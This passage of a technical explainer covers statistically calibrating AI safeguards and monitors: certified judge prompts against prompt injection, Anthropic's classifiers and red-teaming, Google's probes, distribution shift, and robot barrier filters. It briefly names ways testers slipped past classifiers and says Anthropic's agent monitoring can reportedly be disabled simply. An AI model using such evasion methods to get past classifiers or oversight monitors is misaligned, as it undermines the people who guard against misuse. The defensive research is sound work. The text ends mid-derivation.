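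These answers are so coarse that the method can count every sequence of answers the search might have received. It divides δ among these sequences, much as the Bonferroni correction divides it among a fixed list of prompts. Each check leaves less error probability for later ones, with failed checks reducing it faster, and the search stops when no valid answer remains. The method uses the harmless calibration cases only at the end, to choose among the certified prompts.

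Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside text, such as a web page, and Deepset contains direct attacks in a user's message. The other two contain answers that may reveal a confidential system prompt or someone's private data. The table gives results on separate test cases with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. A dash means the procedure certified no prompt.

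| Dataset | Limit α | Fixed pool: miss rate | Fixed pool: false alarms | Adaptive: miss rate | Adaptive: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | – | – | 1% | 22% |
| BIPIA | 20% | – | – | 14% | 15% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| Deepset | 10% | – | – | 4% | 6% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| System-prompt leaks | 30% | 21% | 22% | 8% | 40% |
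| Private data | 30% | 15% | 3% | 22% | 4% |

Every certified prompt met its limit on misses. The adaptive search found a certifiable prompt in every setting, including those where the fixed pool had none. On system-prompt leaks, however, its prompt blocked almost twice as many harmless answers as the fixed pool's. A prompt that a standard optimiser wrote without such a limit raised false alarms on only 5% of BIPIA's harmless cases but missed 40% of the attacks.

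A single test can't show that a guarantee holds with 90% confidence, so the researchers repeated the adaptive search on 50 random divisions of BIPIA, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The search certified a prompt in 49 divisions at α = 20% and in all 50 at α = 30%, and no certified prompt exceeded its miss-rate limit on the test cases. With δ at 10%, about five violations in each series would have been acceptable. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, roughly half the limits, so the margins were wider than necessary, and a less conservative method could probably have reduced the false alarms.

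Each certificate covers new attacks that come independently from the same source as the calibration attacks. The experiments met this condition because the researchers shuffled each dataset and split it at random. A company would meet it only if its calibration attacks were a random sample of the attacks its users will send. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the mix of attacks or in the judge model can invalidate a certificate, and that certificates do not cover attackers who adapt.

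The limits are also high for a safeguard against serious harm. A developer would need at least 528 calibration attacks to certify one of 20 prompts at a miss rate of 1%, even if the prompt caught all of them. Deepset has 149 and the system-prompt dataset has 140.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked a user's request with one classifier and the model's answer with another, adding 23% to computing costs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testers got past this design by scattering a harmful question across computer code, or by telling the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The 2026 version reads each answer together with the request, which makes such disguises easier to detect.

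In the experiments that led to the new system, Cunningham and colleagues based the final threshold on the false-alarm rate. They chose the score at which a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of these conversations are presumably harmless, so the flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate.

The successor has two stages. A flag from the first leads only to a second check, so the first stage's threshold can be much lower. For an early version, the researchers set it to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from earlier tests. In production, about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges (5.5%) go to the second stage and 5 (0.05%) end in a refusal. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the whole system's miss rate can't be lower than the first stage's.

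Anthropic paid people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming, and measured security by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries. The testers tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions and an automated grader rates each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 design, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found one in 198,000 queries to the production system, or 0.005 per thousand, after more than 1,700 hours of testing.

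This rate is weak evidence about the miss rate. A single vulnerability is a reusable method that might get thousands of harmful requests through, while many of the queries in the denominator are failed steps towards finding one. The counts are also small. If the two systems had the same true rate and queries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Two intermediate designs also had lower rates than the old system, which makes a real improvement more likely, but Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

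The paper reports something closer to a miss rate for one component, a probe that read the guarded model's activations. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. A Clopper–Pearson bound on this figure would be too optimistic, because attempts by the same tester are likely to resemble each other.

### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data not used for training.

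They set the threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on the same validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions have a weight of 2. The validation data contain no examples of this last kind, so the threshold in effect minimises

$$10 \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate}.$$

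Under this rule, lowering the threshold enough to add 0.1 percentage points of false alarms is worthwhile only if it removes more than one percentage point of misses. The rule sets no maximum miss rate. The probe the researchers selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, and up to 42% of attacks of kinds absent from the validation data.

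Google also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either system alone, although the error bars are wide.

Neither company's method gives a statistical bound on the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues report none, and the main results of Kramár and colleagues include error bars only for the weighted error. One likely reason is that most of a company's harmful examples come from testers and synthetic prompts, which may not resemble real attacks. By contrast, a company has enough harmless traffic to measure its false-alarm rate almost exactly.

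### One harmful request in 100,000

In the earlier email example, 1% of the messages were phishing, but requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a safeguard catches 99% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the safeguard catches 99 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

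$$\frac{99}{99 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%.$$

If the safeguard refuses flagged requests automatically, it refuses about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If people review the alarms, their time limits how many the safeguard can raise. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company passes about 50 cases a week to researchers, after a second automated stage removes false alarms. A team that reviewed a random 50 of the 5,099 alarms in the example would expect to find one real case.

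Suppose instead that the team can review 500 alarms for every 10 million requests. If 99 of these are real, only 401 can be false, so the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.004%, less than a tenth of its current level. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this may push the miss rate above its limit. The developer would then need a better monitor, more reviewers or another automated stage.

How wide the margin should be also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose lowering the threshold halves the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but doubles the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. If 200 of every 20 million requests are harmful, the safeguard now catches one more of them on average and raises about 10,000 more false alarms. The wider margin is worth it only if missing one harmful request is worse than 10,000 false alarms. That may be true of a request that could help someone build a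 biological weapon, but it isn't true of most spam.

Google's weights can be read in the same way. The false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, but harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so each false alarm changes its rate much less than each miss does. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a single miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

### An outside view of the evidence

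Companies also monitor their own AI agents for misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says countermeasures would be "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment the company already knows about, and "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. These phrases don't correspond to a risk level α or a confidence parameter δ.

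METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

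Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led some who saw them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. ai.rud.is notes that the monitoring does not cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways, but the details are only in the unredacted report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If they are right, the monitoring evidence can't support the low rating by itself, and Anthropic will need stronger evidence as its models become more capable.

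## Does the margin hold when the inputs change?

The guarantees for a calibrated threshold assume that future harmful requests come from the same process as the calibration set. Few deployments keep that process fixed, because users bring new topics and languages, the product reaches new groups, and developers update the model. Even a careful attempt to repeat a process can change the data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) recount in *Robust Validation* that when researchers built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures, error rates rose by 50% to 100%.

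### What can change

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. For example, Finnish requests might grow from 2% to 20% of all harmful requests, while any particular request remains as harmful as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

What counts as harmful can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is known as concept shift. A question about how a program reads image files may be harmless until someone finds a security flaw in that code. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) points out that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs but not in the relation between inputs and labels. A developer can see that more requests are in Finnish, but needs new labels to learn that an old kind of request has become dangerous.

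Finally, the scores can change even when the requests and their labels do not. This happens when the developer installs a new version of the monitor or runs it with different settings.

### How much a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |Q(A) - P(A)|.$$

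Let $P$ be the distribution of harmful requests behind the calibration set, and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. A miss is the event that a harmful request scores below the threshold $t$, so

$$Q(\text{score} < t) \le P(\text{score} < t) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If a threshold had a miss rate of 1% before a shift of 5%, its miss rate afterwards is at most 6%. A plausible shift can come close to this limit. If 5% of harmful requests now arrive in a language the monitor can't interpret, and all of them get low scores, the safeguard misses all of these and 1% of the rest, or 5.95% in total.

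Most shifts of this size do less damage, and some reduce the miss rate. A shift affects the miss rate only if it changes the scores, and the distance between the two score distributions is never larger than the distance between the two request distributions. If users start writing longer requests but the monitor scores them as before, the miss rate stays the same.

The shift adds to the miss rate, so its relative effect is largest for strict targets. A 5% shift can raise a 10% miss rate to 15%, and a 1% miss rate to 6%, six times the original rate.

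### Assuming a limit on the shift

A developer who can bound the shift can allow for it in advance. Cauchois and colleagues introduced robust conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold that works for every distribution within a given distance of the calibration distribution. This set of distributions resembles the Wasserstein ball from robust control, but uses a different measure of distance.

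The calculation is simplest for total variation. If the shift is at most ε, the developer calibrates for a miss rate of α − ε. For the developer with 500 harmful requests, a 1% target and a shift of at most 0.5%, the rank rule gives $k = \lfloor 0.005 \times 501 \rfloor = 2$, so the threshold drops from the fifth-smallest score to the second-smallest. A high-confidence guarantee at δ = 5% would need at least 598 harmful requests.

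If the shift ε is as large as α, the only sufficient threshold is one that blocks everything. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) derive this limit in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* for systems that predict whether a robot will break a safety rule. With only 500 requests, the developer reaches the limit at a smaller shift, about 0.8%.

Even small physical changes can exceed such limits. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector without moving it too fast near the inspector. They shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of starting positions was nearly 10%, and the researchers estimated a distance of 5.1% between the corresponding distributions of prediction errors. Their target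 failure rate of 20% leaves room for such a shift, but a target of 1% would not.

Other measures of distance leave more room. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so it grows quickly when rare cases become many times more common. If it is at most ρ, a miss rate of $p$ can rise to at most

$$p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one group's share of harmful requests doubles from 20% to 40%. The total variation distance is 20%, so robust calibration with that distance can't achieve a 1% miss rate. The chi-squared divergence is 0.25. Under that limit, a 1% miss rate could still rise to 6%, but calibrating for 0.037% keeps it within 1% and takes about 2,700 harmful requests. However, the chi-squared divergence is infinite if deployment contains any kind of request that could not have appeared in the calibration set, so a developer who uses this measure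 assumes that no such requests will arrive.

Zhao and colleagues estimated their limit by comparing 800 simulated runs from before the shift with 800 from after it. This was useful for checking the theory, but a developer with 800 labelled harmful requests from deployment could calibrate on those instead. In practice, the researchers suggest that engineers treat ε as a tuning parameter. The follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), also starts from an assumed limit.

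Unlabelled traffic can't supply the limit either, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a completely new kind of attack could replace every harmful request and shift the distribution of harmful requests by 100%, while shifting the distribution of all traffic by at most 0.001%.

Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing ρ from the variation within the calibration data. Their method searches for regions of the input space where the model does worst, ignores regions below a minimum size, and sets ρ so that the target holds in the remaining ones. They reason that future data may shift as much as one part of the present data differs from another. This is a sensible minimum, and they describe the approach as well motivated but heuristic. It gives no information about attacks that are absent from the calibration set, and it splits a set that is already small.

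### Reweighting the calibration set

When the developer can tell how the inputs have changed, a worst-case allowance may be unnecessary. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Each case $x$ gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in deployment}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in calibration}}.$$

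For a safeguard, the rank rule becomes a weighted one. A new request $x$ with score $s$ may pass only if

$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \le s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)} \le \alpha,$$

where the sums run over the harmful calibration requests. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. If the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and harm has not changed, the marginal guarantee holds again. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also derives high-confidence guarantees by calibrating for a stricter level.

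Large weights shrink the useful sample. Suppose that 10 of the 500 harmful requests are in Finnish, and that Finnish now accounts for about half of all harmful requests. Each Finnish request then counts 50 times as much as one of the others. A common heuristic, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses, converts the weights into an effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(10 \times 50 + 490)^2}{10 \times 50^2 + 490} = \frac{990^2}{25{,}490} \approx 38.$$

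That is well short of the 99 requests that a 1% target needs. The weighted rule gives a similar result. For a new Finnish request, the left-hand side is at least 50/1,040, or 4.8%, so the safeguard must block every request in Finnish. It can let through a request in another language if none of the Finnish calibration requests and at most eight of the others score as low as that request. The developer would need 2,500 harmful requests with the same mix of languages before the safeguard could let any Finnish request through.

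If the calibration set has no Finnish requests, there is nothing to reweight. *KMM-CP* (2026), a weighted method, states the usual condition that any input possible in deployment must also have been possible in calibration.

In practice, the developer also has to estimate the weights. A standard way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, then $p/(1-p)$ is proportional to the weight. Ai and Ren prove that, when the weights are scaled to average 1, errors in them can raise the miss rate by up to half the average error size. To be sure that a 1% target miss rate does not rise above 2%, the developer therefore needs an average error of at most 0.02.

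For a safeguard, the ratio must describe harmful requests, but the unlabelled traffic is almost entirely harmless. If the chance that a given request is harmful has not changed, the ratio for harmful requests differs from the ratio for all traffic only by a constant, which cancels out of the rule. This works only if the calibration requests came from earlier traffic. If paid testers wrote them, the developer has to compare the testers' requests with real harmful ones, which someone must first find and label.

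Ai and Ren's method reweights the data for the change in inputs that the developer can estimate, then adds a worst-case allowance by calibrating more strictly in case the relation between inputs and labels has also changed. The allowance therefore does not have to cover changes that the developer can observe, but the limit on the remaining change is still an assumption.

### Detecting a shift in the scores

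A developer could instead watch for signs of a shift and act when they appear. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong trained to recognise harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

Each test stream started with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones. Leong used five kinds of shift:

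- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long conversations
- real jailbreak prompts from public collections
- prompts ending in a string of characters that a program had optimised to mislead a classifier

The shift detector, which needs no labels, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions exceeds a limit that Leong set using streams without a shift.

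The detector raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and there was no alarm on a parallel stream without a shift, which happened in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. The detector took an average of 28 prompts to detect paraphrases from DeBERTa's scores and 86 from ShieldGemma's.

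A deployed safeguard would face a harder task, because these streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong notes that the test measures whether the detector catches a constructed change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, that share had to be at least 20% for the detector to catch the shift at least 80% of the time. A test that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a change in all the harmful requests would affect 0.001% of traffic, thousands of times less than either test needed.

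Harmless variation, however, can set off the detector. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the rate of false shift alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using similar mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong had first removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so the full mixture might have caused more alarms.

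### When reweighting fails silently

Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' calibration after an alarm. Each classifier gave a set of plausible labels that was meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The share of cases in which the set contains the true label is called the coverage. Leong estimated the weights from embeddings, the vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers that the classifiers use to represent a prompt.

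For three of the four classifiers, reweighting had almost no effect. Each prompt was represented by so many numbers that the program meant to tell old prompts from new ones separated them perfectly. Every calibration case then had an estimated weight near zero, and the software raised them all to its minimum of 0.1, which made the weights equal and therefore useless. On paraphrases, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to about 18%, and the weighted method raised it by only 1.5 percentage points.

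The developer might not notice this, because the effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which normally means the calibration set fits the new data well. DeBERTa's weights didn't collapse in this way, and reweighting raised its coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, which was still below the target.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers restored much of the lost coverage. On the real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong did not measure the effect of compression on the other shifts.

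With the repaired weights, the calibration set's effective sample size was only about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. Samples of these sizes may be enough for a 10% error rate, but not for a 1% miss rate.

No guarantee covers these results, because the labels changed along with the inputs (all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful) and the software departed from the exact weighted rule. But the collapse doesn't depend on those choices. In a control test on Text-Moderation, the program separated two random halves of the same unshifted data with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on new ones, which means it had memorised the prompts. A developer can check for this by testing the program on prompts it has not seen and counting how many weights are at the minimum.

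### Mild and harmful shifts

A developer can't tell from a shift alarm alone whether the safeguard has become worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding out. In its example, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis from patients' records. The model needs no repair if more young adults arrive, because it already predicts well for them. It does need repair if the new patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

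WATCH runs two tests in parallel. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at the model's errors, and checks whether each new error ranks among the calibration errors as it should. Both accumulate evidence as bets, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The response depends on which test finds a change:

- If the input test finds a shift, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration data. As long as the weighted errors look normal, it treats the shift as mild and raises no alarm.
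- If the errors look abnormal despite the reweighting, it raises an alarm and attributes the problem to an extreme change in the inputs.
- If the errors look abnormal but the inputs do not, it raises an alarm and attributes the problem to a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

On images with mild corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as a similar test without reweighting. Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and labels in three tabular datasets. WATCH detected the change after 121 to 183 cases on average, while a method with comparable false-alarm control that tracked the model's loss directly took 514 to 985. The test without reweighting was just as fast, so the benefit of reweighting was fewer unnecessary alarms.

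WATCH needs the true label to compute an error. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but a company rarely finds out whether a request its safeguard let through was harmful. Reviewers could label a random sample of traffic, but if one request in 100,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 12 million requests to find 120 harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues did not test WATCH on language models, and they list generative models and AI agents as future work.

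### Changing the model's settings

Developers can also cause a shift even if their users don't change. Lowering a language model's temperature makes it favour its most probable answers more strongly. Quantization stores the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Either change can alter the scores of a monitor that relies on the model's probabilities.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models under one combination of quantization level and temperature, then measured their coverage under another. They used three quantization levels and four temperatures, and set a coverage target of 90%. The calibration and test questions came from the same benchmarks. The table gives average coverage when the deployed models used 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5.

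| Benchmark | Same settings in calibration | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In the worst case on MMLU-Pro, the error rate was nearly five times the 10% target. On a fourth benchmark, which tests commands for mobile devices, the average effects were within a few percentage points of the target. Average coverage on DBpedia-14 with different settings also varied by model, from 79.5% to 94.6%, so a developer can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

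Low temperatures in deployment caused the largest failures. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause harm. But their averages include calibration settings that differ in both, so they don't show how much harm quantization causes alone.

The audit tested multiple-choice and classification tasks rather than safeguards, but a monitor that prompts a language model for the probability that a request is harmful uses the same kind of score. A change in settings is also much easier to correct for than a change in users, because developers usually know which settings they use. They can run the monitor on the same 500 labelled requests under the new settings and choose the threshold again. If the settings vary during deployment, they can calibrate under each one and use the lowest threshold, as they would for subgroups that the safeguard can't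 tell apart. The equivalent rule restored the target coverage in nearly all of the audit's tests, but it made the lists of possible labels longer.

A new version of the guarded model may require new labels. If the monitor scores only the user's request, the old labels remain valid. If it scores the model's answers, someone must label the new version's answers to the same 500 requests before the developer can calibrate again.

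## What if the safeguard's own actions change the data?

A safeguard's actions can shift its own data even when nothing else changes. Suppose an engineer widens the margin of a robot's barrier filter. The robot now turns away from walls earlier and more sharply, so it makes movements that hardly occur in the calibration data, and its model may be less accurate for them. By changing the robot's actions, the margin can change the model errors it was supposed to cover.

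A safeguard for an AI agent has the same problem. When it blocks one action, the agent may try another way to finish the task. The monitor then has to score actions that the agent would not have proposed without the safeguard.

### A margin that creates its own errors

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this loop makes a safe system unsafe. The example can be read as a robot at distance $x$ from a wall, with control $u$. The model predicts that the distance grows at the rate $u$, but it actually changes at the rate $-(1+x)u$, so the model gets even the direction wrong. The engineer collects calibration runs with a controller that always applies the same negative control, which moves the robot away from the wall, so every run is safe. The engineer then sets the margin $r$ high enough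 to cover the model's error in a share $1-\alpha$ of runs.

Once the filter uses $r$, it permits only controls at the wall for which the model predicts movement away from the wall at a rate of at least $r$, which means $u \ge r$. The real robot instead drives into the wall at speed $u$, so the model's error is $2u$, at least twice the margin. A larger $r$ doesn't help, because the filter then requires a larger $u$ and the error grows with it.

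The conformal guarantee fails here because the calibration errors came from a different controller than the deployed one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the margin in rounds. In each round, the engineer collects new calibration data with the current controller and limits the change in the margin, so that the model's error can grow by no more than a fixed budget, which the new margin already allows for. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also limit how much behaviour may change at once. They use data from a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new, untested one may depart from it.

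### Margins that failed on trained robots

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured the problem in simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Each robot has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which the learning algorithm adjusts to earn more reward. A barrier filter corrects the policy's actions using a model fitted to recorded data. They set the filter's margin to cover the model's error on 95% of held-out steps. Their main tasks involved carts that balance a pole, quadrotors (drones with four rotors), and two legged robots with a speed limit, Walker and HalfCheetah.

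The margin covered the error on 94% to 96% of steps in new runs of the policy that collected the data. With newly trained policies, coverage fell as low as 3% for the quadrotors and 0.2% for HalfCheetah. Coverage tended to be lower for policies whose actions were further from those of the collecting policy.

The collecting policy had almost always chosen the same action in the same state. In a typical case, only about 3% of the variation in its actions was independent of the state. A model fitted to such data can't separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy takes it. For one quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, as in the example above. Even so, coverage on the collecting policy's own runs stayed near the target.

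Kushwaha and Biron then collected new data with much larger random variations in the actions and refitted the models. The table shows the share of steps on which the margin covered the error, for the policies trained on each task.

| Task | Little variation, median | Little variation, lowest | More variation, median | More variation, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
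| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0.2% | 53% | 2% |

With varied data, median coverage returned to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Some policies still had low coverage, mainly those that drove the motors to their limits. Coverage for the walking robots stayed far below the target, probably because the model represents contact between feet and ground poorly.

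Keeping the poor quadrotor models and recalculating the margins from the new policies' errors restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. For some altitude limits, the largest correction the motors could make in one step was then 0.71 times the margin, which often leaves a filter with no permitted action. More calibration data from the right policy therefore couldn't replace a better model.

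### From one step to a whole run

Even a margin that is correct at each step guarantees little about a whole run. The usual way to cover a run of $T$ steps with $J$ constraints is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk $\alpha$ equally among the checks, so each gets $\alpha/(TJ)$. With 500 steps, two constraints and α = 5%, that is 0.005%. The rank rule of conformal prediction then needs at least 19,999 calibration errors to give a finite margin. With fewer, the margin is infinite and forbids every action.

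Kushwaha and Biron withdrew the conformal safety theorems for whole runs that earlier versions of their paper contained. They had too few calibration errors on every cart and quadrotor task, and the policy that collected the data differed from the deployed one. More calibration errors would not have fixed that mismatch.

Such a guarantee would also be stronger than safety requires. An error larger than the margin matters only when the robot is close to a limit. The quadrotors were close to one on at most 3% of steps, so they could be safe even with mediocre coverage. But Walker was close to its speed limit on 69% of steps, and HalfCheetah on 99%.

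### Testing the complete system

Kushwaha and Biron therefore test the policy and its filter together, and count unsafe runs instead of large errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the risk level α, the confidence parameter δ, the number of test runs and a list of candidate margins, usually from the largest to the smallest.
2. Carry out fresh runs with the first margin and count the unsafe ones.
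3. If an exact binomial test at level δ rejects the hypothesis that more than a share α of runs are unsafe, repeat the test with the next margin on the list.
4. Stop at the first margin that fails, and deploy the last one that passed.

This is the fixed-order testing of *Learn then Test*, except that each candidate margin is tested on its own data, collected while the system runs with that margin. The safeguard's effect on the data therefore doesn't invalidate the test. The procedure can select a margin whose risk is above α only if it passes the first such margin on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee requires independent runs and a policy that no longer changes, but no assumptions about the model or how errors on successive steps are related.

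The researchers set α and δ to 5% and tested each margin on 300 runs. A margin passed if at most 8 of those runs were unsafe. The candidate margins ranged from eight times the original down to zero. Of 80 policies for the carts, quadrotors and walking robots, 68 passed with at least one of the margins. The researchers then ran each certified policy 200 more times, and the worst policy was unsafe in 4% of those runs.

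With one of the two learning algorithms, SAC, all 20 quadrotor policies passed with a margin of zero, so the calibrated margins had been unnecessary. The walking robots needed larger margins. With its original margin, Walker broke its speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but about 80% of its runs contained at least one violation. Margins two to four times as large reduced that to 0.1% of runs. Walker's average reward fell from 2,546 to 318, because the robot stayed safe largely by moving slowly. HalfCheetah's fell less, from 2,710 to 1,878.

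On one navigation task, where the robot had to run along a corridor, 26% of the SAC policies' runs were unsafe with the original margin, and none of the five policies passed with any margin up to eight times as large. To avoid a wall, the robot first had to turn and then push, but the filter could not plan this because it looks only one step ahead. On another navigation task, where the robot circled inside a square, all ten policies passed without a margin.

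Testing the candidates in the wrong order can also cause a failure. For the carts, the largest margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so the procedure stopped before it reached the smaller margins that worked. The researchers then tested a second list on fresh runs, and all 20 cart policies passed. Because they used this list only after the first had failed, the error probability for the two stages together is up to 10% instead of 5%.

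A certificate covers only the conditions of the test. When the researchers made the quadrotor 5% heavier, SAC policies that had passed at the normal weight broke the altitude limit in every 3D run. Replacing the learned model with an exact model of the normal quadrotor made no difference. The researchers then repeated the tests with random changes in weight, delays and other disturbances, and certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies. But up to 16% of the 3D runs with extra weight were still unsafe, because the 5% limit on unsafe runs applies to the average over all conditions.

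A developer could test an AI agent and its safeguard in the same way, by running complete tasks in a test environment and checking each for harm. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, each candidate threshold would again need 299 clean results, each from a complete task drawn at random from the work the agent will do.

### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require a frozen system. It changes the margin after every step in response to the latest error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a target error rate α and a working level $\alpha_t$. At step $t$, the margin is the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the recorded errors do not exceed. Let $\text{error}_t$ be 1 if the new error exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise. The update is

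$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{error}_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, each exceedance lowers the working level by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and each step without one raises the level by 0.0005. One exceedance therefore cancels out 19 good steps, which keeps the long-run rate near one in twenty.

The proof is short. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so no error can exceed it and the level rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, every step counts as an error and the level falls. It therefore always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up all the updates gives

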